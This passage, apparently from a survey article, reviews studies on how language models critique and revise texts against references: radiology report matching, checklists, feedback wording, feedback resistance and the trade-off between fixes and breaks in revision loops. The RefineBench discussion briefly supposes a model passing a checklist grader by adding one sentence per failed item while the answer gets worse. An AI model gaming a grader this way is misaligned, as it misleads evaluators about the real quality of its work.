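Error counts can also be inaccurate even when the correlation is good. Bologna and colleagues tested several models and prompts on chest X-ray reports and found that most counted too many errors when radiologists had found fewer than six, and too few when radiologists had found more. Agreement was also lower for rarer error categories, such as wrong location or severity.

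Missing findings are harder to count than invented ones. Bologna and colleagues had a model insert one to three errors into correct reports. With GREEN's prompt, GPT-4.1 mini's count correlated at 0.91 with the true number of invented findings but only 0.75 with the number of missing ones. All the methods they tested undercounted when more than one finding was missing. A critic can notice an invented finding while reading the candidate, but it has to go through the reference to notice a missing one. RadMatch's rule that every reference finding must end up in a pair or on the unmatched list should help, although nobody has tested that rule separately.

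Corbière and colleagues also had three radiologists review 1,091 of RadMatch's decisions on 60 pairs of reports. The radiologists confirmed 98.5% of the matching decisions and 93.6% of the errors. They could see RadMatch's decision before giving their own, which probably raised these figures. Even so, of the 100 errors RadMatch had rated significant, they kept that rating for only 75 and downgraded most of the rest to insignificant. The matching is therefore more reliable than the severity ratings.

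### One prompt or several

Corbière and colleagues also gave the same model both reports in a single prompt and asked for the number of significant errors. As the table shows, this prompt did about as well as the full RadMatch procedure, and clearly better on the total number of errors in body CT reports. Splitting the reports into findings did not by itself make the count more accurate.

The separate steps made it easier to tell serious errors from harmless ones. On body CT, the single prompt was supposed to count only significant errors, but its count correlated about as well with the radiologists' insignificant errors (0.46) as with their significant ones (0.42). RadMatch's correlations were 0.45 with significant errors and 0.17 with insignificant ones. RadMatch also shows which two findings each error came from. A reviser needs this information and can't get it from a number alone, so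 the extra steps are more useful in a critique than in a score. They take longer, about 10 seconds for a pair of chest X-ray reports and 50 seconds for a pair of body CT reports on two consumer graphics cards.

Using a better model does not seem to help. Corbière and colleagues ran RadMatch with eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. These two, the newest commercial models, were no better overall than openly available ones that run on a hospital's own computers. Only a very small model did much worse.

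*Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li et al., June 2026) examines whether models can tell serious errors from harmless rewording. It uses 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports, half in which the candidate has an error that could affect treatment and half in which it differs only in harmless ways. For instance, changing "left upper lobe nodule" to "pulmonary nodule" loses the location a doctor needs, while changing "hepatic lesion in segment 7" to "right hepatic lobe lesion" is harmless by the paper's criteria.

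They tried two ways of prompting the model. In the one-pass version, it listed the errors and rated their severity in a single answer. In the two-pass version, it first listed all the differences, then rated each one as critical, significant or insignificant in response to a separate prompt.

| Model | One pass: serious errors flagged | One pass: harmless changes accepted | Two passes: serious errors flagged | Two passes: harmless changes accepted |
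|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% | 98.0% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% | 95.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | 57.5% | 65.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 97.0% | 53.5% | 96.5% | 45.0% |
| LingShu-32B | 99.5% | 64.0% | 97.5% | 5.5% |
| Hulu-Med-32B | 100.0% | 23.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5% | 8.0% | 95.5% | 9.0% |
| MedGemma-4B | 49.0% | 9.0% | 67.0% | 67.5% |

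With one pass, seven of the eight models flagged more than 90% of the reports with serious errors, but only Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted more than two thirds of the harmless changes. The detection rates may overstate how often the models found the actual errors, because a model got credit if it called anything in the report significant, even if it had picked the wrong sentence.

People seem to be much better at ignoring rewording. In the body CT dataset, 16 candidates had a new style but no inserted errors. Radiologists read each twice and noted three errors in total, none significant.

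Separating the two passes raised the average of the two percentages for three models, lowered it for four and left it unchanged for one. GPT-5.1 became more tolerant of harmless changes with little loss on the other measure, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 became less tolerant of them. Anyone choosing between the two kinds of prompt should therefore try both on a few dozen pairs with known answers, including harmless differences as well as errors.

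Lu and colleagues also showed that a model can learn to tell serious errors from harmless changes. They trained small models on 4,000 artificial pairs, half with a serious error and half with a harmless change. After training, MedGemma-4B flagged 75.5% of the serious errors in one pass and accepted 80% of the harmless changes. An option that needs no training is to put examples of both kinds in the prompt, as RadMatch does with examples that radiologists have reviewed.

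A list of errors also can't replace an overall verdict. Bologna and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini count errors using GREEN's prompt and give an overall score using a prompt of their own. The model's error count correlated better than its score with radiologists' error counts (0.56 against 0.37), but the score correlated better with experts' ratings of whole reports from 0 to 5 (0.45 against 0.20). Someone who wants a grade as well as a list of errors should probably ask the model for both.

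### Error spans and checklists

All of these methods start from differences between the two texts. Many report an error as a span, the words in the candidate that are wrong, which shows a reviser where to make the change. Spans suit inventions, contradictions and wrong details, but an omission has no words in the candidate to mark.

To make a checklist, someone turns the reference into a list of yes-or-no questions before looking at any candidate. The critic then answers the questions for each candidate. For the editor's summary of the pool story, one question might be whether a reader would learn that the closure is for repairs. A checklist makes omissions easy to find, and every candidate has to meet the same criteria. However, it can miss invented details. A summary that gave the cost as £2 billion would pass unless a question covered cost or unsupported claims.

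Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *REFINEBENCH*, built checklists for 1,000 problems in subjects such as law, mathematics and the humanities. Some of the problems came with marking criteria. For most of the others, the team gave several models the problem and a reference answer, asked them for a checklist, and then revised it by hand. The final checklists average 9.9 questions. The team used them to grade answers and to give feedback by telling a model which items its answer had failed.

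They then tested the checklists on the reference answers and removed any question to which GPT-4.1 answered "no", since a good answer should not fail its own checklist. This removed only 1.1% of the questions. The test is sensible, but it misses questions that require inessential details from the reference. For example, if a reference essay mentions a particular court case, a question requiring that case will pass the test, even though a good essay could omit it.

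Only someone who knows the subject can catch these questions. Lee and colleagues had six experts with doctorates review the checklists for 100 problems, and the experts judged 821 of the 854 questions (96.1%) appropriate. This review matters more than the automatic test when the reference is one of many possible good texts.

The two methods are complementary. A critic can go through a checklist to find what is missing, then check each claim in the candidate, against the source if there is one, to find what is wrong or invented.

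### Structure, tone, style and length

Some qualities of a text cannot be checked claim by claim. A candidate can get every fact right and still sound nothing like the reference, and the difference may not come from any single sentence. People also find these qualities harder to judge.

People agree less often about which of two texts is closer to an author's style than about which covers the requested content better. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which people saw a sample of an author's writing, a writing request and two model-written responses, only one of which came from a model that had seen samples of the author's style. Three people judged each of 396 cases. They agreed 77.9% of the time on which response covered the content better, 64.1% on which was closer to the author's style, and 40.0% on which they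 would use in their own writing. When the same people judged 129 of the cases again a month later, the figures were slightly lower, at 73.6%, 61.5% and 38.5%.

Even these figures may overstate agreement. The three annotators could rate both responses equally good, and they chose one over the other in only 91, 35 and 43 of the 396 cases, so much of their agreement may come from ties.

Jangra and colleagues also tested whether models and simpler measures could tell which of two texts was closer in style to a reference, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4.1 was right 96.1% of the time when the wrong choice was by another author and of a different kind, such as a news report beside song lyrics. This fell to 80.7% when both texts were of the same kind but by different authors, and to 67.8% when a model had written both and only one imitated the author.

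BLEU, an old word-overlap score, reached 63.1% on this last task, and its difference from GPT-4.1 could be due to chance. This is surprising because overlap scores judge content poorly. Jangra and colleagues offer one possible explanation, that longer samples contain enough of an author's habitual words for overlap to reflect style. When people did choose one of the two model-written texts, neither GPT-4.1 nor any other measure agreed with them much more often than chance. A critic's opinion that a candidate "doesn't sound like" the reference is therefore weak evidence, at least when the two are already similar.

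Breaking style down into features that a program can count is more useful. For *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave models the first 500 words of human texts and asked them to continue in the same style. The researchers compared each continuation with what the human author had written next. A program counted 67 features, such as past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, and combined them into six dimensions that the linguist Douglas Biber had identified in 1988. One dimension runs from informal, interactive writing to dense, informational writing. Another measures how much a text resembles a story.

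People are not perfectly consistent either, so the researchers also measured how much each author's style changed between the two parts of the same text. Their score for a model on dimension *d* is

b_d = (average difference between the human and model continuations) / (standard error of the difference between the two human parts).

If the average difference were 3 points and the standard error 0.1, the score would be 30. Most of the models wrote text that was more informational and less abstract than the human continuations, and that depended less on context to make clear what it referred to. They mostly kept to the original level of storytelling. With the right settings, some models stayed very close to the human style.

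A standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, so a high score shows that a model reliably differs from people on average, but not that a reader would notice the difference in one text. A critic with one candidate and one reference should instead check whether the difference is larger than the author's normal variation. Human authors' second parts were on average 1.5 points more informational than their first parts, so a shift of that size may not be a fault. A critic with several samples from the author can measure this variation directly. If the author's average sentence length ranges from 14 to 22 words across those samples, a candidate averaging 20 needs no correction.

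Structure is easier to compare than tone because the critic can outline each text, using a few words to describe what each paragraph does, and then match the outlines as it would match claims. For example, the reference might open with the council's decision and the candidate with the history of the pool. Milička and colleagues did not measure this kind of difference, and the radiology studies barely cover it. A different order is a fault only if it makes the text worse for its readers or breaks a required format.

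Matching claims can miss repetition, so length needs a separate check. When Corbière and colleagues appended a second copy of each chest X-ray report to the original, RadMatch's error count hardly changed, because a repeated finding matches the same reference finding again. GREEN's score even improved. A program can count the words and look for repeated sentences, so the critic only has to judge whether the extra length is useful.

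## Wording fixes that a reviser can apply

A list of mismatches shows where the candidate differs from the reference, but the reviser still has to decide what to do about each one. A suggestion is easier to apply if it contains five things:

- the place, meaning the exact words to change or the point where missing material should go
- the fault, such as a wrong side or a missing amount
- the evidence, meaning the passage in the source or reference that shows it is a fault
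- the severity, so that the reviser can deal with the most important faults first
- the change, preferably in words that the reviser can copy into the text

In the radiology example, Candidate A put fluid around the wrong lung and left out a nodule. A critic could turn these two mismatches into weak or strong suggestions:

| Mismatch | Weak suggestion | Strong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the left lung instead of the right | "Check the description of the fluid." | "In the first finding, change 'left lung' to 'right lung', as in the reference report. Serious: a doctor might drain the wrong side." |
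| 9 mm nodule missing | "The report is incomplete." | "After the finding about fluid, add '9 mm nodule in the left lung', which is in the reference report. Serious: the nodule could be cancer." |

A reviser that follows the weak advice about the fluid might change the amount but not the side. The complaint that the report is incomplete is riskier, because a reviser that can't see the scan or the reference might invent a finding to fill the gap.

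The strong suggestions copy the reference because the radiologist's report is the accepted account of the scan. For the pool summary, the evidence should come from the article. If the reference is a style sample, the critic should describe the difference and keep any replacement text on the candidate's own subject.

Research on essay marking has produced a similar list. In *FeedEval*, Chu, Kim and Yi (2026) trained small models to score feedback on whether it refers to particular parts of the essay, proposes a change the student can make, and agrees with the marking criteria. They then picked the best and worst of eight comments that GPT-5.1 had written on each aspect of an essay. A very small model revised 300 essays with each kind of feedback, and education experts preferred the version based on the best comments in 70.3% of cases. Those comments were better on all three qualities, so the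 result doesn't show which quality helped most.

Normally a critic sends a message and the reviser rewrites the whole answer. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests a method in which another model corrects the faulty sentence and deletes any later text that depended on it, and the reviser continues from there. On a set of hard science questions, Qwen2.5 7B started at 10.3% correct. After nine rounds of feedback, it reached 46.0% with ordinary messages and 69.1% with in-place corrections.

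In an intermediate version, the reviser received the corrected text in a new message, with the old conversation still attached, and reached 61.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from putting the correction in its place in the text, and the rest from hiding the old mistakes. In mathematics, however, the intermediate version did no better than ordinary messages. The method supplies both a location and a finished edit, so it can't show how much a location helps by itself.

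A critic can also test its wording by checking the resulting revision. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), trained people explained what was wrong with a model's video caption and how to fix it. The model then rewrote the caption. If the new caption was still wrong, the person revised the critique and the model tried again.

### Verdicts, problems and solutions

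A critic can describe a fault in more or less detail. When a report puts fluid on the wrong side, the critic can give only a verdict ("The report is wrong"), state the problem ("The fluid is on the wrong side"), or give the full solution ("Change left to right").

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend compared these levels directly in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026). They started with a strong model's answers to 500 difficult requests, mainly in programming and mathematics. Gemini 3 Flash made four faulty copies of each answer by reversing a cause and its effect, deleting a crucial detail, swapping a name or number, or reversing a logical condition. It also imitated a hurried user's feedback at each level, such as "Nope", "Are you sure about X?" or "Wait, X is actually Y". Two models then revised the faulty answers, and a judge given the right correction checked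 whether the error was gone.

| Feedback | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Bare verdict | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Statement of the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Full solution | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Gemini 3 Flash found most of the errors without help, so more detailed feedback added little. The smaller Qwen3 8B improved most when the feedback went from stating the problem to giving the full solution, but even then it left about a fifth of the errors in place.

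A bare verdict may sometimes be worse than no feedback. When an answer reversed cause and effect, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the error 79.6% of the time after a bare verdict and 84.8% of the time with no feedback. The difference could be due to chance, since there were about 100 such answers, but a reviser that knows only that something is wrong could easily change the wrong thing.

Feedback also gives the reviser another attempt, which might help by itself. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) controls for this in a task where models translate ordinary language into formal logic. It compares feedback that identifies the error with a generic instruction to try again because the translation was incorrect. All four models tested were more accurate with the informative feedback, by 9.6 to 26.5 percentage points, and the two largest gains were in small models.

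The three levels also reveal different amounts of the reference. A verdict reveals only that the candidate falls short of it, a statement of the problem reveals where, and a solution reveals part of the reference itself. Depending on the fault, stating the problem sometimes reveals the solution too. "The fluid is on the wrong side" reveals the answer because there are only two sides, but "A finding is missing" does not reveal that the finding is a nodule.

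If the goal is only to repair a text and the reference is right, the critic has no reason to withhold the full correction. But in a test of how well a model revises, a full solution would let the model copy the answer. Teachers have a similar reason to withhold solutions. Chu and colleagues found advice to do so in education research but left it out of their own criteria because an essay has no single right answer.

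### Finding a fault and fixing it

A reviser can fail because it doesn't know what is wrong or because it can't fix it. RefineBench (Lee et al., November 2025), a set of 1,000 problems with checklists, helps separate these causes. Lee and colleagues tested 34 models, each of which wrote an answer and could then revise it up to four times. An answer passed only if it met every item on its checklist.

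In self-refinement, the model received no feedback and decided whether to continue. Most models barely improved, and many got slightly worse. Scores changed by between -2.5 and +2.6 percentage points from the first round to the fifth. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest final score, but its score rose only from 29.5% to 31.3%.

In guided refinement, the model received the checklist items its last answer had failed. Claude Opus 4.1's score rose from 18.7% to 98.4%, compared with 20.8% when it revised without them. Guidance was not enough for every model, as GPT-5 reached 79.0% and the small Llama 3.1 8B only 30.1%.

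For two models, Lee and colleagues also tried showing the whole checklist without saying which items the answer had failed:

| What the model saw before revising | Gemini 2.5 Pro, final score | Llama 3.1 70B, final score |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 31.3% | 4.6% |
| The whole checklist | 75.8% | 48.2% |
| The items its last answer had failed | 94.7% | 69.7% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that models can often fix a fault but struggle to identify what needs fixing. The table only partly supports this. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.4 points higher with full guidance than with no feedback, but 44.5 of those points came from seeing the checklist, before anyone had pointed out a failure. A model may be quite good at finding faults and still not guess which points a marker wants.

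A more serious objection is that, in guided refinement, GPT-4.1 used the same checklist to give feedback and to score the revised answer. Since most of the checklists came from reference answers, a failed item could reveal part of the reference. A model could pass by adding one sentence for each failed item, even if the answer became clumsy or gained a new error that the checklist didn't cover.

In another RefineBench test, models that were told about only half of the checklist items handled those well but still struggled with the rest, so the improvement was narrow. RefineBench is therefore good evidence that strong models can carry out specific requests, but weak evidence that the revised answers were better overall. A separate set of criteria, or readers who had not seen the checklist, would measure quality more fairly.

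The models in RefineBench are also out of date. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released newer ones, so its exact scores are a poor guide to current systems. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They gave five models 30 tasks that depended on specialist material, and measured how many of the first answer's failed requirements the best later attempt met.

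Answering again from scratch, with no feedback, repaired 36.5% of the failures. A verdict alone repaired 34.4%, and a critique from a model that had not seen the marking criteria repaired 36.8%. When the critic had the criteria, its critique repaired 73.8%. The criteria also determined the score, so the objection to RefineBench applies here too. But the comparison with fresh attempts still shows that a critique without the criteria repaired about as many failures as another attempt.

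A verdict without an explanation was more useful in programming. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 17 to 26 percentage points more problems when told that its previous code had failed than when it made the same number of independent attempts. It could apparently work out what was wrong by rereading the code. Two weaker models gained almost nothing. A critic should therefore focus on what the reviser could not work out alone, which in a reference-based critique is often something in the reference.

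### When good feedback does not lead to a fix

Even very good feedback can leave errors uncorrected. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues gave models up to ten chances to correct wrong answers on nine tasks, including mathematics, science and general knowledge. A second model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the feedback using the correct answer, the full solution where one existed, and all previous attempts. A program removed the final answer from the feedback so the reviser could not copy it.

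The revisers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning. Detailed feedback helped them much more than the message "The answer is wrong". With detailed feedback, Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, 26.7 points higher than with that message. The competition has only 30 problems, so this is a difference of eight problems. On science questions, Maverick scored 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points.

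Progress usually slowed after two to four rounds. Jiang and colleagues estimated what each model would have scored if it had used all the sound feedback it received. The best models stayed 15 to 25% below that level on AIME and 3 to 8% below it on the science questions.

They then had another model sort Claude 3.7 Sonnet's remaining errors on four tasks. Depending on the task, Claude had failed to use clear, correct feedback in 62.8% to 100% of these errors. Poor feedback accounted for at most 30.8%. People who checked a sample agreed with the sorting 96% of the time.

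Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations and found little support for any of them:

- Models that were more confident in their first answer were no less likely to correct it.
- Models were no more resistant to feedback about well-known subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views.
- Problems that needed more reasoning steps were not noticeably harder to correct.
- Different models got stuck on different questions, so a few impossible questions could not be the cause.

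Part of the trouble was that, on multiple-choice questions, models often went back to one or two options that the feedback had already rejected. A reviser that never repeated a rejected option would need at most four attempts at a four-option question, even if it learned nothing else. Making the models' output more random barely helped. Results improved when the researchers sampled 25 answers in each round and discarded those the model had already tried, but they still fell short of the estimated level.

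Jiang and colleagues call the problem "feedback resistance", but some of it may be inability. No model exceeded 20% after ten rounds on an artificial form of multiplication with unfamiliar rules. A model that can't do the arithmetic will fail even if it understands the feedback.

These results seem to conflict with RefineBench, where guided models did well. The difference is more likely to come from the tasks than from the models, because both studies tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which rose from 8.4% to 93.3% with guidance in RefineBench. A failed checklist item often specifies what to add, but a reviser given a hint about a mathematical error still has to redo the calculation and work out the answer itself. A critic that has the correct wording should therefore supply it, unless there is a reason to keep it hidden.

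Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Llama models are now several generations old. Newer models may well use feedback better, but they don't always use it. Yen and colleagues examined 842 revisions by various models, most of them newer than those in *Feedback Friction*. Claude Opus 5.5 labeled 44% of the revisions as addressing all the feedback, 34% as addressing some of it and 22% as addressing none. A second model gave the same label in 80% of the cases it checked.

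In one case, GPT-5.2 was instructed to act as an adviser on ways to earn extra money and to decline questions on other subjects. When a user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, it answered. After receiving feedback that it should have declined, it still answered in every later attempt and changed only the painting job it recommended. Gemini 3 Flash received the same kind of feedback and eventually declined and passed.

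Some failures are easy to detect. Nearly half of the revisions by Qwen3 Coder Flash, a small programming model, were identical to the previous attempt. If each suggestion quotes the words to change, a program can check whether those words are still there. This check doesn't show whether the new wording is right or whether the reviser has damaged something else.

### Short and detailed feedback

Extra detail can also make a critique harder to use. *Feedback as an Interface* (Liu, Tomori and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on translations between English, German, Spanish and Chinese. Seven models translated sentences from parliamentary records and commented on their own and one another's work. Another model then rewrote 29,400 of these comments in different styles, with instructions to keep the same score, main fault and recommendation.

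In one example, the German source said that heart disease causes more deaths than everything else combined, but the translation read "more than any other single factor". The short version of the feedback gave the score, the two phrases that needed correcting and an instruction to revise them. The long version also described what the translation got right, explained each error and justified the score.

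Revisions based on short feedback averaged 83.30 out of 100 on an automatic quality measure, and those based on long feedback averaged 80.67. Short feedback did better for all seven models in all six translation directions. It also did better on a second automatic measure. When Liu and colleagues asked the critics to write short or long feedback from the start, the advantage shrank to 1.15 points.

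However, short feedback mostly just did less harm than unedited feedback. The original translations averaged 83.46. Revisions based on short feedback scored slightly lower, and those based on unedited feedback averaged 82.13. On a smaller sample, asking the translator to try again without feedback raised the score by 0.39 points.

The critics in this study had no reference translation, and their prompt asked only for a score, so their comments may have been poorer than a careful reference-based critique. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and much weaker than the best current ones. A stronger reviser might handle a long explanation better.

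The evidence on tone and layout is less clear. Neutral wording and labeled fields scored about 1.5 points higher than unedited feedback on the main measure, while praise and harsh wording both scored slightly lower. But labeled fields showed no benefit on the second measure. When the rewriting model adopted a negative tone, it also sometimes made a minor fault sound serious, so those comments differed in more than tone.

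Liu and colleagues did not control for length when comparing short and detailed comments, so they can't say whether the extra words or their content caused the harm. Until someone tests this, the safest material to cut is praise, repeated explanation and justification of the score. Comments should still identify the passage and the proposed change, and a short quotation from the source or reference is usually enough evidence.

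## Revising without making the text worse

Even when a critique is correct and clearly worded, the revised text can be worse than the draft. A reviser may ignore a suggestion, as Yen and colleagues found, or it may follow the suggestion and damage a sentence that was already right. Most systems apply critiques in a loop:

1. The critic reads the draft and lists its faults.
2. The reviser changes the draft.
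3. A checker, a person or another model tests the result.
4. The loop stops, or starts again from the new draft.

An overall score doesn't show how many faults a revision fixed and how many it introduced. If a draft meets 84 of 100 requirements and the revision meets 86, the reviser may have fixed two faults and introduced none, or fixed 12 and introduced 10. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) gives an example from Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 arithmetic problems and the number of correct answers fell from 191 to 183 after one round. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so the totals show only that GPT-4 broke between 8 and 17 correct ones.

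### What one round fixes and breaks

Kumar and colleagues counted the requirements that revision fixed separately from those it broke. They used IFEval, a test in which a program can check each requirement, such as a length limit or a required keyword. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B wrote 1,080 responses, which had to meet 1,664 requirements in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash criticized the responses, and each model then revised its own. Kumar and colleagues scored the responses before and after revision with the program because a model might share the critic's errors and count them as improvements.

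The drafts met 84% of the requirements. The reviser could always see the original instruction, but the blind critic saw only the response.

| What the reviser received | Requirements broken | Net change | Requirements met afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique from the blind critic | 331 | −14.5 points | 70% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 56 | +2.5 points | 87% |
| Informed critic, limited to naming types of requirement | 78 | +0.9 points | 85% |
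| Informed critic, writing freely | 64 | +3.8 points | 88% |
| The program's exact list of failed requirements | 13 | +5.9 points | 90% |

The blind critic's reports led to no more fixes than the bare instruction to revise (90 compared with 98), but to six times as many breaks (331). In 185 of those breaks, the critic had complained about a requirement that the response already met. It had not mentioned the other 146 requirements, which the reviser broke while editing something else.

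The informed critic did only slightly better than the bare instruction, and slightly worse on a subset of 300 responses. These results are strong evidence against acting on a blind critique, but weak evidence that an informed one is worth the effort.

Hiding the whole instruction from the critic is also an unusually hard test, so Kumar and colleagues tried a more realistic version on the 300 responses. They gave the critic the user's request with all the checkable requirements removed, as if a company had put them in separate instructions to its chatbot. The revisions still broke 66 requirements and fixed 28, a net loss of 8.0 points, and two repeat runs gave almost the same result. In another test, a critic given a random 63% of the requirements produced a gain of 4.2 points, close to the 4.8 points with all of them.

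### Further rounds and other tasks

Kumar and colleagues ran the loop on the same 300 responses for three rounds, with a new critique each time. With the blind critic, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 73.1%, then to 70.6% and 68.3%. With the informed critic, it rose by 4.8 points, then 2.5, then 0.2, to about 92.6%. With only an instruction to revise, it rose to about 91.0% after one round but had fallen to 89.9% after three.

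They also ran one round on 300 questions from HaluEval and 300 school arithmetic problems, with Llama 3.1 8B as the reviser. The blind critic saw the HaluEval questions without the supporting knowledge, and the arithmetic solutions without the problems. They then repeated all three tests with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the critic. The table gives the percentage-point change after one round, using the 300-response subset for instruction following.

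| What the reviser received | Instruction following | Question answering | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only an instruction to revise | +5.9 | −3.0 | −19.3 |
| Blind critique, Gemini | −12.0 | −3.7 | −3.7 |
| Blind critique, Haiku | −9.2 | −7.3 | −3.7 |
| Informed critique, Gemini | +4.8 | +1.3 | −2.0 |
| Informed critique, Haiku | +7.1 | +15.7 | +5.7 |
| Feedback from the program | +7.4 | +4.7 | +3.0 |

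Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance, including both results for Gemini's informed critiques outside instruction following. But blind critiques lowered the score in every column, and Haiku's informed critiques raised it in every column. Two repeat runs with Haiku changed the scores in the same directions. The harm from blind critiques therefore seems fairly general, while the benefit of informed ones depends on the critic. Even when Gemini was shown the problem, only about 20% of its complaints about arithmetic were right.

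Haiku's informed critiques also beat the program's feedback on questions and arithmetic. On those tasks, the program reported only that the answer was wrong, while Haiku could explain the mistake.

The bare instruction to revise helped in one task but hurt in arithmetic, where the reviser broke 69 of 265 correct solutions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a reviser can reread an instruction and check its response against it, but has nothing new to consult after finishing a calculation, so it may change a correct answer just because someone asked for a change. They did not test this explanation.

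Their revisers were small models, and better ones can do much more with accurate feedback. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models up to eight chances to meet requirements such as an exact word count, while a program reported every remaining violation. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, but Qwen3 1.7B managed only 17.4%. Model size did not reliably predict success. When four small models revised the same drafts to an exact length, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 76 to 85% of the time, while the other three succeeded 8 to 34% of the time, even though one was nearly twice its size. The reviser is therefore worth testing as well as the critic. All the feedback was correct, so these results don't show how the best models respond to false complaints.

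### The break-even condition

Whether a round helps depends on how good the draft already is. Let p be the share of requirements that the draft meets, f the share of unmet requirements that the reviser fixes, and b the share of met requirements that it breaks. The round gains f(1 − p) and loses bp, so it improves the draft only if

f(1 − p) > bp, or equivalently f / b > p / (1 − p).

In the IFEval experiment, about 266 requirements were unmet and 1,398 were met before revision, so p was 0.84. A round of revision would help only if the fix rate was more than 0.84 / 0.16 = 5.25 times the break rate. With only an instruction to revise, the models fixed about 37% of the unmet requirements and broke 4% of the met ones. That ratio is about nine, so the round helped. With the blind critic, they fixed 34% and broke 24%, a ratio of 1.4, so fewer requirements were met after the round than before.

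Reitich derives the same condition and points out that it tightens quickly as p rises. The fix rate must be 3 times the break rate when p is 0.75, but 19 times when p is 0.95. At 0.95, a reviser that breaks more than about 5% of what is right will make the draft worse even if it fixes every fault. If the IFEval models had started with 95% of requirements met and kept their fix and break rates from the bare instruction, they would have fixed about 1.8 requirements in every 100 and broken 3.8.

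A critic's precision, the share of its complaints that are correct, also falls as drafts improve. Suppose a critic flags 80% of unmet requirements and 20% of met ones. In a draft that meets 50 of 100 requirements, it makes 40 correct complaints and 10 false ones, for a precision of 80%. In a draft that meets 95, it makes 4 correct complaints and 19 false ones, for a precision of 17%. A critic that helps with rough drafts can therefore make polished ones worse, unless it raises far fewer false alarms.

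In one of Reitich's experiments, revision made one model less accurate and another more accurate. Two small models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, attempted 500 arithmetic problems, then tried again after seeing each other's solutions. Llama corrected 32 answers but changed 114 right answers to wrong ones, so its score fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Mistral corrected 263 and got only 10 newly wrong, rising from 34.6% to 85.2%. Mistral had far more wrong answers to fix, but it also fixed a larger share of them and lost a smaller share of its right ones, so the starting scores explain only part of the difference.

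The condition also predicts the result of repeated revision. After one round, the new share is p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f. If the rates stay the same, the share moves toward f / (f + b), where gains and losses balance. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives this limit for a model that repeatedly corrects its answer to one question. It builds on the distinction *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) drew between keeping right answers and repairing wrong ones.

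With a fix rate of 37% and a break rate of 4%, the limit is about 90%. With the blind critic's rates, it is about 59%, well below where the drafts started. The limit is only a rough guide because real rates change between rounds, as the easy faults tend to get fixed first.

### Damage outside the requested change

The break rate can be high even when every complaint is right. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied five research agents, which are systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. Each research question came with a list of points that a good report should cover. A model turned one point that the report had missed into a natural-sounding request, and the agent revised the report. Other requests were only for format changes, such as adding a short summary, or for the agent to reflect on its report and revise it.

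The agents carried out more than 90% of the specific requests. But when asked to add or correct one point, they dropped or weakened an average of 31% of the points they had already covered. At that rate, if a report covers 14 of 20 points, a revision to add one more drops or weakens about four of the 14.

Requests about format damaged 21% of the covered points, even though they should not have affected the content. Averaged over the three kinds of request, the share of points damaged ranged from 16% to 28%, depending on the agent. A model made these judgments, and two people who checked 60 of them agreed with about 96%.

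Citations also got worse, and Perplexity's agent returned a report with none 68% of the time when asked to reflect. Over several rounds, agents also undid earlier fixes. Perplexity's agent carried out about 90% of each new request, but after three revisions only 66% of everything requested was still in place.

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies on 75 questions. In one, GPT-4.1 turned the request into a list of specific edits for the agent, with an instruction to change nothing else. In the other, a separate model, Qwen3 30B, made the revision with access to web search.

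| Agent that wrote the report | Method of revision | Covered points damaged | Change in coverage | Change in citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | Request sent directly | 29.6% | −3.7 | −22.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | List of edits | 16.1% | +2.2 | −26.3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Separate reviser | 10.7% | +5.1 | −30.4 |
| DR Tulu | Request sent directly | 25.6% | +0.6 | −4.1 |
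| DR Tulu | List of edits | 14.1% | +3.4 | +1.3 |
| DR Tulu | Separate reviser | 9.5% | +5.8 | −8.4 |

Changes are in percentage points, and citation accuracy is the share of cited claims that their sources support. Both remedies prevented much of the damage to content. The separate reviser prevented the most, but it did worst on citation accuracy for both agents, which measuring coverage alone would not have shown.

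The agents also did less damage when one message contained several requests. This suggests sending all the well-supported complaints together instead of one at a time.

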